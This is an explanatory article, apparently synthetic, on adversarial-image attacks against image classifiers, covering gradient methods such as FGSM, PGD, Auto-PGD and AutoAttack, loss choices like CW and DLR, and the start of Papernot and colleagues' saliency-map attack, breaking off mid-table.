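# Small-perturbation attacks on image classifiers: how saliency-map and gradient methods make adversarial images

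## What counts as an adversarial image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "school bus" or "the digit 7". An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered to make a classifier mislabel it, although a person can still recognise what it originally showed. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered picture and the original. Some perturbations change the whole picture faintly, while others change a few pixels strongly. Many papers use the term "adversarial example" instead, and security researchers often call these attacks "evasion attacks". The attacker changes only the input to the trained classifier and does not interfere with its training.

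Most methods for making adversarial images rely on the classifier's derivatives, which measure how its outputs would respond to a slight change in each pixel. The first of two central papers, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), introduced a way to find the few pixels whose change does most to push an image into a chosen wrong class, and calls the results "adversarial samples". The second, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot and a partly different group, 2016), deals with an attacker who cannot inspect the classifier's internals and trains a substitute model to imitate it.

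### From pixels to a label

A picture reaches the classifier as a list of numbers, x. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), once someone has divided the usual brightness levels of 0 to 255 by 255. A neural network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and bends them with a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the weights. At the end comes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, Z₁, Z₂ and so on, and a last step called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

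pⱼ = exp(Zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Zₖ)

People read the pⱼ as probabilities. The label is the class with the largest pⱼ, which also has the largest logit because softmax preserves order. In the digit network that Papernot and colleagues attacked, an ordinary 7 from the test set gets 0.99 for the class "7" and nearly 0 for each of the other nine.

Training uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The loss is a number that is large when the network is wrong. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the derivative with respect to the pixels. This gradient with respect to the input has one entry per pixel. A positive entry means that brightening the pixel a little raises the quantity being differentiated, and the size of the entry measures how steeply that quantity changes. For a small perturbation δ, the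 total change is roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the change in its pixel. The attacker can differentiate the loss, a logit or a probability, and the methods differ partly in this choice.

Papernot and colleagues use a network with only two inputs to show how steep such a slope can be. They trained it on logical AND, so the output should be 1 when both inputs round to 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 0.37) the output is 0.11, which is right. At (1, 0.43) the correct answer is still 0, but the output is 0.95, so adding 0.06 to one input flips the answer. When either input is close to 0, the slope is nearly flat and the same change has very little effect. An attacker can use the gradient to tell which case applies.

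Research on these attacks often uses three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, including 60,000 for training. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and trucks. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, which classifiers usually sort into 1,000 classes.

### The attacker's problem

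Take an image x that the classifier labels correctly, and a wrong label t. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that label(x + δ) = t, and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i

Here ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of δ. If the attacker will accept any wrong label, the first condition becomes label(x + δ) ≠ label(x). The second condition ensures that x + δ is a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

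No known formula gives the smallest perturbation that changes a deep network's classification of an image. The network's function is nonlinear and non-convex, so a search that follows the gradient can get stuck at a local optimum. Every practical attack is therefore an approximation. When an attack succeeds, the size of its perturbation is an upper bound on the true minimum. A failed attack is only weak evidence that no small perturbation would work, because a better search might have succeeded on the same image.

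### Four measures of size

The literature mostly uses four measures of perturbation size. L0 is the number of pixels that change. L1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs. L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. These measures can give very different results, as two perturbations of an MNIST digit show.

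| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels change by 1.0 each | 32 | 32 | √32 ≈ 5.7 | 1 |
| All 784 pixels change by 0.1 each | 784 | 78.4 | √7.84 = 2.8 | 0.1 |

The 32 strong dots are the smaller change under L0 and L1, while the faint change over the whole picture is smaller under L2 and L-infinity. A limit of 0.1 in L-infinity would allow the faint change and rule out the dots, and a limit of 40 pixels in L0 would do the reverse. The dots are realistic, since Papernot and colleagues changed an average of 32 pixels in each successful attack on a digit, about 4% of the image, and set each pixel to full white. Their attack is small in L0 but about as large as possible in L-infinity.

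L2 also depends on how many pixels the image has. A change of 0.1 to every value gives an L2 of 2.8 on an MNIST digit but about 39 on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks. L-infinity is 0.1 in both cases. Comparing L2 figures from different datasets therefore tells you little.

The definition requires that a person still recognises the picture. None of the four measures captures this directly; they are stand-ins that a computer can calculate. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable but changes a great many pixel values.

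In their survey *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) doubt that an attacker needs to keep changes small. They argue that in most uses no person checks the inputs, and a classifier cannot distinguish a large perturbation from a small one. They see small perturbations mainly as a test of robustness, meaning whether a model's output stays the same when its input changes slightly. This seems right about attackers' motives, but the definition still needs some limit on the change. Without one, an attacker could replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7, and the label "7" would no longer be an error.

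### Two forms of the problem, both from 2013

A larger perturbation makes it easier to cause a confident error, so the attacker has to trade size against error. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, divide attacks into two families according to how they make this trade. Minimum-norm attacks insist on the wrong label and search for the smallest perturbation that produces it, as in the problem above. Fixed-budget attacks accept any perturbation up to a limit, the budget ε, and search for the one that causes the worst error:

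maximise error(x + δ) such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i

A fixed-budget attack succeeds or fails on each image, which gives a success rate at that budget, ε. A common budget is 8/255 in L-infinity, or up to eight brightness levels per pixel. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, and researchers usually report the mean or median. The median is the budget at which half of the images would get a wrong label. The full list of distances also gives the success rate at any budget, which is the share of images with distances at or below that budget.

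Attacks on learned classifiers are older than either family. Serban and colleagues trace them to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by changing the text of the e-mails. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first came out in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to attack nonlinear classifiers as well. They attacked small neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with the widest margin they can find. The serious application was detecting malicious PDF files, and handwritten digits served as a toy example.

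Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 MNIST images to tell 3s from 7s. They then altered a 3 step by step, limiting the total change in brightness (the L1 distance) to 5,000 levels. This is 19.6 on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, or roughly the change needed to turn twenty black pixels white. The SVM reliably classified the result as a 7, although it looked only slightly like one. In another run, they added a term that rewards similarity to real 7s, and the result was a mixture of the two digits. Such a mixture may not count as an adversarial image, since it is no longer clear what a person would call it.

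The fixed-budget form has a practical advantage. A defender can easily stop an input that only just crosses the boundary between two classes by shifting the decision threshold a little, but an input that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence would still be misclassified after such a small shift.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used the minimum-norm form, which looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier give a wrong label. They measured the change by its L2 norm and searched with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, credits them with the first attack on deep image classifiers. They report that for every network and every image they tried, they found an adversarial image that was hard to tell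 from the original. In their printed examples, AlexNet, an influential ImageNet classifier of the time, recognises each original but labels each altered copy "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such images was 0.0065, less than two brightness levels out of 255.

Szegedy and colleagues also compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on MNIST. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which for a digit is the L2 size divided by 28. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, adversarial perturbations averaging 0.058 (an L2 of about 1.6) reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%. Larger random noise, of strength 0.1, caused no errors in the same network, and noise of strength 0.3 caused 5%. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters much more than its length. Random noise almost never points in a direction that causes errors, so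 attackers use the gradient to find one.

Linear classifiers without any hidden layer failed in the same way, at average distortions between 0.062 and 0.14, so depth is at most part of the cause. The most resistant of them, at 0.14, misclassified a fifth of the ordinary test digits. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial images lie in "pockets" so improbable that a test set almost never contains such an image, even though there is a pocket near almost every image. They said they did not understand how often adversarial images occur.

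### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

A success rate means little until one knows what counted as success and what the attacker had to work with. Papernot and colleagues sort attacks on deep networks along these two lines, beginning with four goals of increasing difficulty:

- Confidence reduction: the attacker makes the classifier less certain, and the label may stay the same.
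- Misclassification: the attacker wants any label other than the original one.
- Targeted misclassification: the attacker produces an input, of whatever kind, that gets one chosen label. A field of speckles that a network classifies as a digit would do.
- Source/target misclassification: the attacker starts from a particular picture and wants a particular wrong label for it, for instance this 0 read as a 7.

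The difference between the last two goals matters for the definition. Researchers have made noise patterns that a network confidently labels "television". These achieve targeted misclassification, but they are not adversarial images, because they have no original content for a person to recognise. Later authors usually use a coarser division between untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, and targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen label and nearly always start from a real picture. Serban and colleagues note that the literature on adversarial examples does not explore confidence reduction.

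The second line is knowledge, in five levels from most to least:

1. Training data and architecture. The attacker has everything: the training images, the training algorithm and its loss function, the layers and the weights.
2. Architecture. The attacker knows the layers and the trained weights but has no training data. The name is a little misleading, since "architecture" elsewhere usually leaves the weights out.
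3. Training data. The attacker can collect images like those used in training but does not know the network, and can train some common network on them in the hope that it behaves similarly.
4. Oracle. The attacker can submit inputs and read off the resulting classifications, possibly only a limited number of times.
5. Samples. The attacker holds a pile of inputs with their outputs and cannot choose new inputs. Papernot and colleagues suspect that such pairs help only in very large quantities.

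They call the ordering loose, and it is, because an attacker with good data but no access to the model is not obviously stronger than one with unlimited queries. There is a clearer division just below the second level. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient directly, which is usually called the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks the weights and has to get a gradient some other way or work without one. Serban and colleagues also keep a grey-box category for partial knowledge.

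The saliency-map attack of 2015 belongs to the second level and aims for source/target misclassification, the hardest of the four goals. The substitute-model attack of 2016 works at the oracle level, using only the labels the target returns. Biggio and colleagues had already tried a similar attack on their PDF detectors. Their less informed attacker knew the type of classifier, trained a copy on labels collected from the target, and computed the gradient on the copy.

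## Attacks that follow the gradient of the loss

The L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues was slow because it ran a new optimisation for every image. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that a single gradient calculation is often enough. Its fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a fixed-budget attack that moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Most of the stronger attacks in this family repeat that step with smaller moves.

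### Many small changes add up

FGSM comes from an argument about linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier separates 3s from 7s with a score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant, and a positive score means "3". The attacker has a 3, may change each pixel by at most ε, and wants the lowest possible score. A perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. Since the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, the best choice is always the full ε, with the sign opposite to that of wᵢ. Every term then pushes the score down, and the total shift is

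ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels.

An MNIST digit has n = 784 pixels. With m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), an image of a 3 with a score of 2 has a probability of 0.88 before the attack. The attack lowers its score to −1.92 and its probability to 0.13, although no pixel changes by more than a tenth of its range.

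Random signs change the score far less because most of the pixels' effects cancel. If every weight has size 0.05, a random perturbation of the same strength typically shifts the score by about 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14, which is 28 times less. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw when they added random noise to digits.

The shift of 3.92 is an upper limit, because a pixel that is already black cannot get darker. The shift grows with n while the L-infinity size stays at ε, but this makes larger images easier to attack only if the weights do not shrink as the number of pixels grows, which the argument does not guarantee.

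Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough. Designers build them largely from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges, such as units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, because such networks are easier to train. An attacker can then treat the loss as a linear function near the image and use its gradient in place of w. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct label y. It is 0.01 when p_y is 0.99 and 4.6 when p_y is 0.01. FGSM raises it in one step:

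x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the loss, ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and sign replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1, leaving zeros unchanged. The attack takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

For a linear two-class model the formula is exact: no other perturbation within the same L-infinity budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. At ε = 0.25, FGSM raised this to 99%. Their results on classifiers with ten classes were the first for the method, on networks without any defence:

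| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. The two values of ε, 0.25 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, are not on the same scale. Preprocessing left the CIFAR-10 pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 is not a tenth of their brightness range. An ε of 0.25 is large for MNIST, but Goodfellow and colleagues note that nearly every pixel is either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. A much smaller change was enough in their best-known example, a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, recognises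 the panda in the original but labels it a gibbon after a change of 0.007 per pixel.

Under the linear argument, many different perturbations can fool a classifier as long as their signs roughly match those of the gradient, so adversarial images need not sit in rare pockets, which is where Szegedy and colleagues had guessed they were. The argument also explains why classifiers without hidden layers fail. The success of FGSM is only limited evidence for it, because a direction can remain harmful over some distance even where the loss is far from linear.

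### Where a single step goes wrong

The gradient measures the slope of the loss at the original image. If the loss surface curves, the slope changes with distance, and a long step in the original direction can overshoot the point where the loss is highest. For example, suppose that changing one pixel by δ changes the loss by δ − 5δ². The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM with a maximum change of 0.3 moves the pixel to δ = 0.3. This changes the loss by 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15, so the network now assigns a higher probability to the correct class. The best change was 0.1, which raises the loss by 0.05. An attacker who moved in steps of 0.01 and recalculated the slope each time would have reached 0.1 and stayed close to it.

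How much an attack gains from taking several steps instead of one depends on the perturbation budget, ε. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, attacked a small MNIST network with FGSM, which takes one step, and with a 20-step attack. At ε = 0.02 the network's accuracy was almost the same under both, 97.67% and 97.58%, as one would expect if the loss is nearly linear that close to the image. At ε = 0.15 accuracy was 60.20% under FGSM and 32.47% under the 20-step attack. At ε = 0.30 it was below 2% under both, which left little room for a difference.

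On photographs, a larger budget can make FGSM hardly more effective. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a widely used classifier. A budget of 2 brightness levels out of 255 halved accuracy. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to a budget of 32, and fell towards zero only as the budget approached 128, where people can no longer recognise the pictures either.

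### Small steps inside a box

Kurakin and colleagues, who wanted adversarial images that they could print and photograph, also tried the obvious repair. Their basic iterative method applies the FGSM step many times with a small step size α, and recalculates the gradient at each new image:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y))), starting from x₀ = x

The Clip function keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid brightness range. If a pixel starts at 250 and ε is 8, its allowed values run from 242 to 255. If a step takes it to 256, Clip sets it to 255.

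Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one brightness level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. A budget of ε = 8 gives 10 steps and ε = 16 gives 20, enough for a pixel to reach its limit with a few steps to spare. Below a budget of 48, the iterative method caused more errors than the single-step method, and its finer perturbations left the picture intact. Above 48, the iterative method stopped improving.

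They also made a targeted version, because ImageNet has many near-duplicate classes and an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They picked the label that the network considered least likely for the original image, and subtracted the gradient of that label's loss instead of adding the gradient for the correct one. This made the network classify a dog as an aeroplane, for instance, and it caused the network to misclassify most of the images it had previously classified correctly, even when the perturbations were fairly small.

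Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same algorithm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it a general form and made it the standard test:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Take a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For an L-infinity budget, this is the sign of the gradient.
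4. If the step has left the allowed region, project back to the nearest point inside it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Projected gradient descent is called descent because optimisation usually minimises something, and the attacker descends on the negative of the loss. Under L-infinity the allowed region is a box, and projecting onto it means clipping each pixel separately, as in the basic iterative method. Under L2 the region is a ball, and the attacker steps along the gradient itself rather than its signs. If δ has become longer than ε, the attacker projects it back onto the ball by multiplying it by ε/‖δ‖. In both cases the image must also keep valid pixel values.

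The random start helps when the original image lies where the gradient is misleading, such as a flat patch where it is almost zero. An attacker can also restart from several random points and count the attack as successful if any run produces an image that the classifier mislabels.

To explore the loss surface, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the box of allowed perturbations around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the runs ended at many different local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the box, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. They therefore conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients of the loss will find much better maxima than PGD. They allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist, but thought gradient-based attacks would have trouble finding them.

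More computation still makes the attack somewhat stronger. On an MNIST network trained on PGD images to resist attack, one run of 40 steps reduced accuracy to 93.2%. Twenty restarts of 100 steps each, fifty times as many steps in total, reduced it to 89.3%. The conjecture also has a weakness that more restarts cannot expose. All of these runs maximised the same cross-entropy loss, and if that loss gives poor gradients, it does so from every starting point.

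### Choosing the step size

The step size and the number of steps together limit how far an attack can move a pixel. Without a random start, 20 steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.20. Running such an attack with a budget of 0.30 therefore tests only a budget of 0.20, and the network will look more robust than it is.

Hummel and colleagues used these settings, 20 steps of 0.01 with budgets up to 0.30, but they switched on the random start, which reduces the problem without removing it. At a budget of 0.30, each pixel starts somewhere between 0.30 below and 0.30 above its original value. A pixel that should go up can reach the upper limit only if it starts at least 0.10 above the original, which happens for a third of pixels. One that starts at the bottom ends at least 0.10 below its original value, when it should be above it. Their network had no defence and got only 0.41% of images right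 at this budget, so the shortfall hardly mattered, but it could matter on a resistant network. To be sure that any pixel can move from one end of its allowed range to the other, the step size times the number of steps must be at least twice the budget (2ε), which here takes 60 steps. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for the same budget.

With large steps, the attack may jump back and forth across the best point. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that PGD with a fixed step often ends in an exact cycle when it cannot make the classifier mislabel an image. Some pixels stay at the edge of the box. Another overshoots its best value, the sign of its gradient flips, and the next step moves it back. Plain PGD computes each step from the current image alone, so once it returns to an earlier image, it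 repeats the same sequence forever.

Their remedy is to store a short fingerprint of each perturbation and stop at the first repeat. The result for each image is the same as if PGD had used all its steps, with up to 96% fewer gradient calculations. This matters because researchers often recommend 1,000 steps or more per image, and against a well-defended network the attacker would otherwise have to run all of them on every image the network still classifies correctly. Attacks on an undefended network succeed quickly. Against one ImageNet network, with each step a quarter of the perturbation budget, the median image needed three steps. The shortcut relies on the gradient at a given image always being the same, so it would not apply directly to a network that adds random noise to its calculations.

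Auto-PGD sets the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of steps. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* after finding that the loss under ordinary PGD levels off after a few steps and that the result depends heavily on the step size. Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole box of allowed perturbations at once, and reduces it during the run.

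It checks its progress at fixed points, which come closer together towards the end. In a run of 100 steps, they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of two things has happened since the last one:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps raised the loss.
- The best loss so far has not improved, and the step size did not change at the last checkpoint.

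After halving the step, the attack returns to the best image found so far and continues from there. If it halves the step at each of the first five checkpoints, the step shrinks from 2ε to ε/16. The attack therefore explores the box widely early in a run and refines the best candidate later.

Auto-PGD also uses momentum, so each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Dong and colleagues had earlier shown that momentum steadies the direction of an iterative attack and makes it more effective.

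### Choosing what to maximise

Cross-entropy is the natural loss for training, but it can fail an attacker. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇ₓ L = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓ Z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓ Zᵢ, summed over the wrong labels i

where the Z are the logits. When the network is very confident, p_y is almost 1 and every other pᵢ is almost 0, so all the terms nearly vanish. In exact arithmetic this would not matter to an attack that uses only signs. Computers round, however. If the correct logit leads by 20, a wrong label has a probability of about two in a billion. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic then stores p_y as exactly 1, and the first term, which would push the correct logit down, drops out of the sum. With a lead of 110, the small probabilities also become 0 and the attacker has no gradient at all.

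A network's gradient can vanish without the network being any more robust. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes none of its labels, but it makes the network look extremely confident and can reduce the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein did the reverse with a published CIFAR-10 defence. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective. Researchers call it gradient masking when the gradient is useless to the attacker even though adversarial images still exist nearby.

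One way out is to work with the logits directly. The CW loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one:

CW = max Zᵢ − Z_y, over the wrong labels i

It is positive exactly when the network gives a wrong label. It contains no exponentials, so confidence alone does not flatten it, but its size still changes with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the same quantity by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

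DLR = (max Zᵢ − Z_y) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

If the logits are 10 for the correct label and 8 and 4 for the next two, the CW loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −2/6, or about −0.33. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes CW to −200 but leaves DLR unchanged. DLR's denominator uses the third-largest logit because with the second-largest, the ratio would equal −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero.

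*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports a case in which cross-entropy badly misled an attack. The researchers gave Auto-PGD a budget of 255/255, which let it turn any image into any other. With that budget, an attack can reduce any classifier that uses more than one label to 0% accuracy, yet Auto-PGD with cross-entropy failed to do so on one of their models, even after extensive tuning. They then switched to what they call a modified DLR loss, which omits the denominator and is therefore the same as the CW loss.

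Another approach keeps cross-entropy but reduces the rounding errors. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier loss called MIFPE, which divides all the logits by the current gap between the top two and then computes cross-entropy as usual. Logits of 40, 10 and 5 become 1.33, 0.33 and 0.17, and the top probability falls from practically 1, where rounding causes trouble, to about 0.6. MIFPE's division always makes the gap 1. The 2025 version, T-MIFPE, instead sets the gap to a value that Yu and colleagues derive from their analysis of the rounding errors. T-MIFPE uses all the logits, while CW and DLR use only a few. Yu and colleagues report that it gives stronger attacks than any of the older losses on MNIST and CIFAR images, though they ran the comparison themselves.

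The choice of loss seems to matter more than the choice of step size. Croce and Hein ran ordinary PGD and Auto-PGD on 43 defended models and measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still labels correctly under attack. A lower figure means a stronger attack. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best all-round version of ordinary PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Changing the loss to CW lowered the figure for ordinary PGD to 50.42%, a drop of more than four points, compared with less than one point from switching to Auto-PGD's steps. With DLR, the figures were 50.47% for ordinary PGD and 48.53% for Auto-PGD.

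Doldo and colleagues argue that Auto-PGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step, and sometimes does worse. Croce and Hein found that, with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD was stronger than all six versions of PGD they tried on 32 of the 43 models. The disputed difference is small, averaging one or two percentage points.

### AutoAttack

Any attack gives only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, so it makes sense to run several attacks that fail for different reasons and count an image as safe only if it withstands them all. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks in this way, with every setting fixed in advance. The table lists the attacks and the robust accuracy that each one left on two published CIFAR-10 defences. Without any attack, the first defence (by Atzmon and colleagues) labels 81.30% of images correctly and the second (by Xiao and colleagues) 79.28%.

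| Part | How it works | Effort per image | Atzmon | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Untargeted, within a fixed budget | 100 steps | 79.67% | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Tries 9 wrong labels in turn, within a fixed budget | 9 × 100 steps | 41.16% | 32.34% |
| FAB, targeted | Uses gradients to find the smallest change for each of 9 wrong labels | 9 × 100 steps | 40.73% | 79.28% |
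| Square Attack | Random search using only the model's output scores | 5,000 queries | 47.99% | 20.44% |
| All four together | An image must survive every attack | | 40.22% | 18.50% |

The Atzmon model appears almost immune when tested with cross-entropy alone. FAB found no adversarial images against the Xiao model, where a random search that uses no gradients did better than both versions of Auto-PGD. For both models, the four attacks together succeeded on more images than the best single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images.

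The nine wrong labels are those with the highest scores on the original image. For CIFAR-10 that is every wrong label, and for ImageNet it is 9 out of 999. On colour images, targeting these labels one by one with the DLR loss led to lower accuracy than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 cases, and the largest difference was more than 12 points. In the targeted version, the numerator of the DLR loss becomes Z_t − Z_y for the target t, and the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits replaces the third-largest logit in the denominator.

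Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It soon became the usual test, partly through RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still uses AutoAttack and RobustBench to evaluate a new kind of network.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) extends Auto-PGD, which uses a fixed budget, with a version that adjusts the budget for each image during a single run to look for the smallest one that works. Its first guess uses the linear argument in reverse. For L-infinity, it divides the correct label's lead by the sum of the sizes of the gradient entries. If the lead is 3.92 and the sizes add up to 39.2 (784 pixels at an average of 0.05), the boundary should be about 3.92/39.2 = 0.1 away. The method covers L1, L2 and L-infinity, and the original AutoAttack experiments covered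 L2 and L-infinity. Neither limits the number of pixels that change.

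## The saliency-map attack of Papernot and co-authors

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), by Papernot and colleagues, is a targeted attack that changes a small number of pixels but can change each one as much as the pixel range allows. In each round, it calculates how every class score responds to every pixel, turns white the two pixels whose change most favors the target label, and checks the network's new classification.

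### The forward derivative

FGSM and PGD differentiate a single number, the loss, and so obtain one slope per pixel. JSMA differentiates the outputs of the network themselves. For a digit with 784 pixels and 10 classes this gives a table of 7,840 slopes, one for each combination of a pixel and a class:

J[i, j] = ∂Fⱼ / ∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is pixel i and Fⱼ is the network's output for class j. The table is a Jacobian matrix, which Papernot and colleagues call the forward derivative.

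Papernot and co-authors introduce the table of derivatives with the small network trained on logical AND, in which moving one input from 0.37 to 0.43 flipped the answer. That network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, so its table has only two entries, ∂F/∂x₁ and ∂F/∂x₂. Plotted over all possible inputs, ∂F/∂x₂ forms a narrow spike along the border between the answers 0 and 1. The two example points lie beside the spike, and the average slope between them is 14.

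The calculation runs from the input towards the output, one layer at a time. For a given pixel, each unit's slope follows from the slopes of the units that feed it:

slope of a unit = (sum of weight × slope over the units that feed it) × f′

where f′ is the slope of the unit's own activation function at its current input. Take a network shaped like the AND example, with made-up weights. Input x₂ feeds the two hidden units with weights 4 and 5, and their values of f′ are 0.25 and 0.16. Their slopes are then 4 × 0.25 = 1 and 5 × 0.16 = 0.8. If the output unit weights them by 8 and −5, its weighted sum has a slope of 8 × 1 − 5 × 0.8 = 4. With f′ = 0.25 at the output, ∂F/∂x₂ is 1, so raising x₂ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.01. A deeper network only repeats the middle step. The method works for any network without loops whose activation functions have derivatives.

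"Forward" refers only to the order of the calculation. Applying the chain rule backward from the outputs gives the same table and usually takes less computation for images. For a digit image, working forward takes 784 passes, one per pixel, while working backward takes 10, one per class. CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, builds the table backward.

Papernot and colleagues call their approach "much more powerful" than earlier gradient methods. The table of slopes does contain more information than the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is a weighted sum of those slopes, with the weight of each class fixed by the network's current probabilities. An attacker who has the whole table can weight the classes differently, but the evidence is mixed on whether doing so finds better adversarial images.

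### Scoring a pixel

Saliency maps began as a way to visualise which pixels matter most to a network's decision. An adversarial saliency map scores each pixel by how well changing it would move the image towards a target class t. It condenses each pixel's ten slopes into two numbers:

αᵢ = ∂F_t / ∂xᵢ

βᵢ = Σ ∂Fⱼ / ∂xᵢ, summed over all classes j other than t

If the attacker intends to brighten pixels, the score is

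S[i] = αᵢ × |βᵢ| if αᵢ ≥ 0 and βᵢ ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

The condition on α excludes any pixel that would lower the target's score when brightened. The condition on β excludes any pixel that would raise the sum of the other nine scores. Since β is a sum, a pixel can pass even if it raises the score of a close rival to the target, as long as the other eight scores fall by more in total.

An attacker can also darken pixels. Darkening moves every output the opposite way, so the signs change places:

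S[i] = |αᵢ| × βᵢ if αᵢ ≤ 0 and βᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Multiplying the two numbers is a heuristic that favours pixels for which α and β are both moderately large in magnitude over pixels for which only one is large. For example, α = 3 with β = −3 scores 9, while α = 5.9 with β = −0.1 scores 0.59.

### Why the attack scores pairs

Very few pixels meet both conditions alone. Papernot and colleagues therefore add up the α values and the β values of two pixels and apply the conditions to the sums, so that one pixel can offset a small failure in the other. In their example, pixel p₁ has α = 5 and β = 0.1. It would raise the target class a great deal, but it fails because it also raises the other classes very slightly. Pixel p₂, with α = −0.5 and β = −6, would lower the other classes sharply but fails because it also lowers the target a little. Together they pass easily, with sums of α = 4.5 and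 β = −5.9. The table adds an invented third pixel, p₃, which passes by itself.

| Candidate | α | β | Score |
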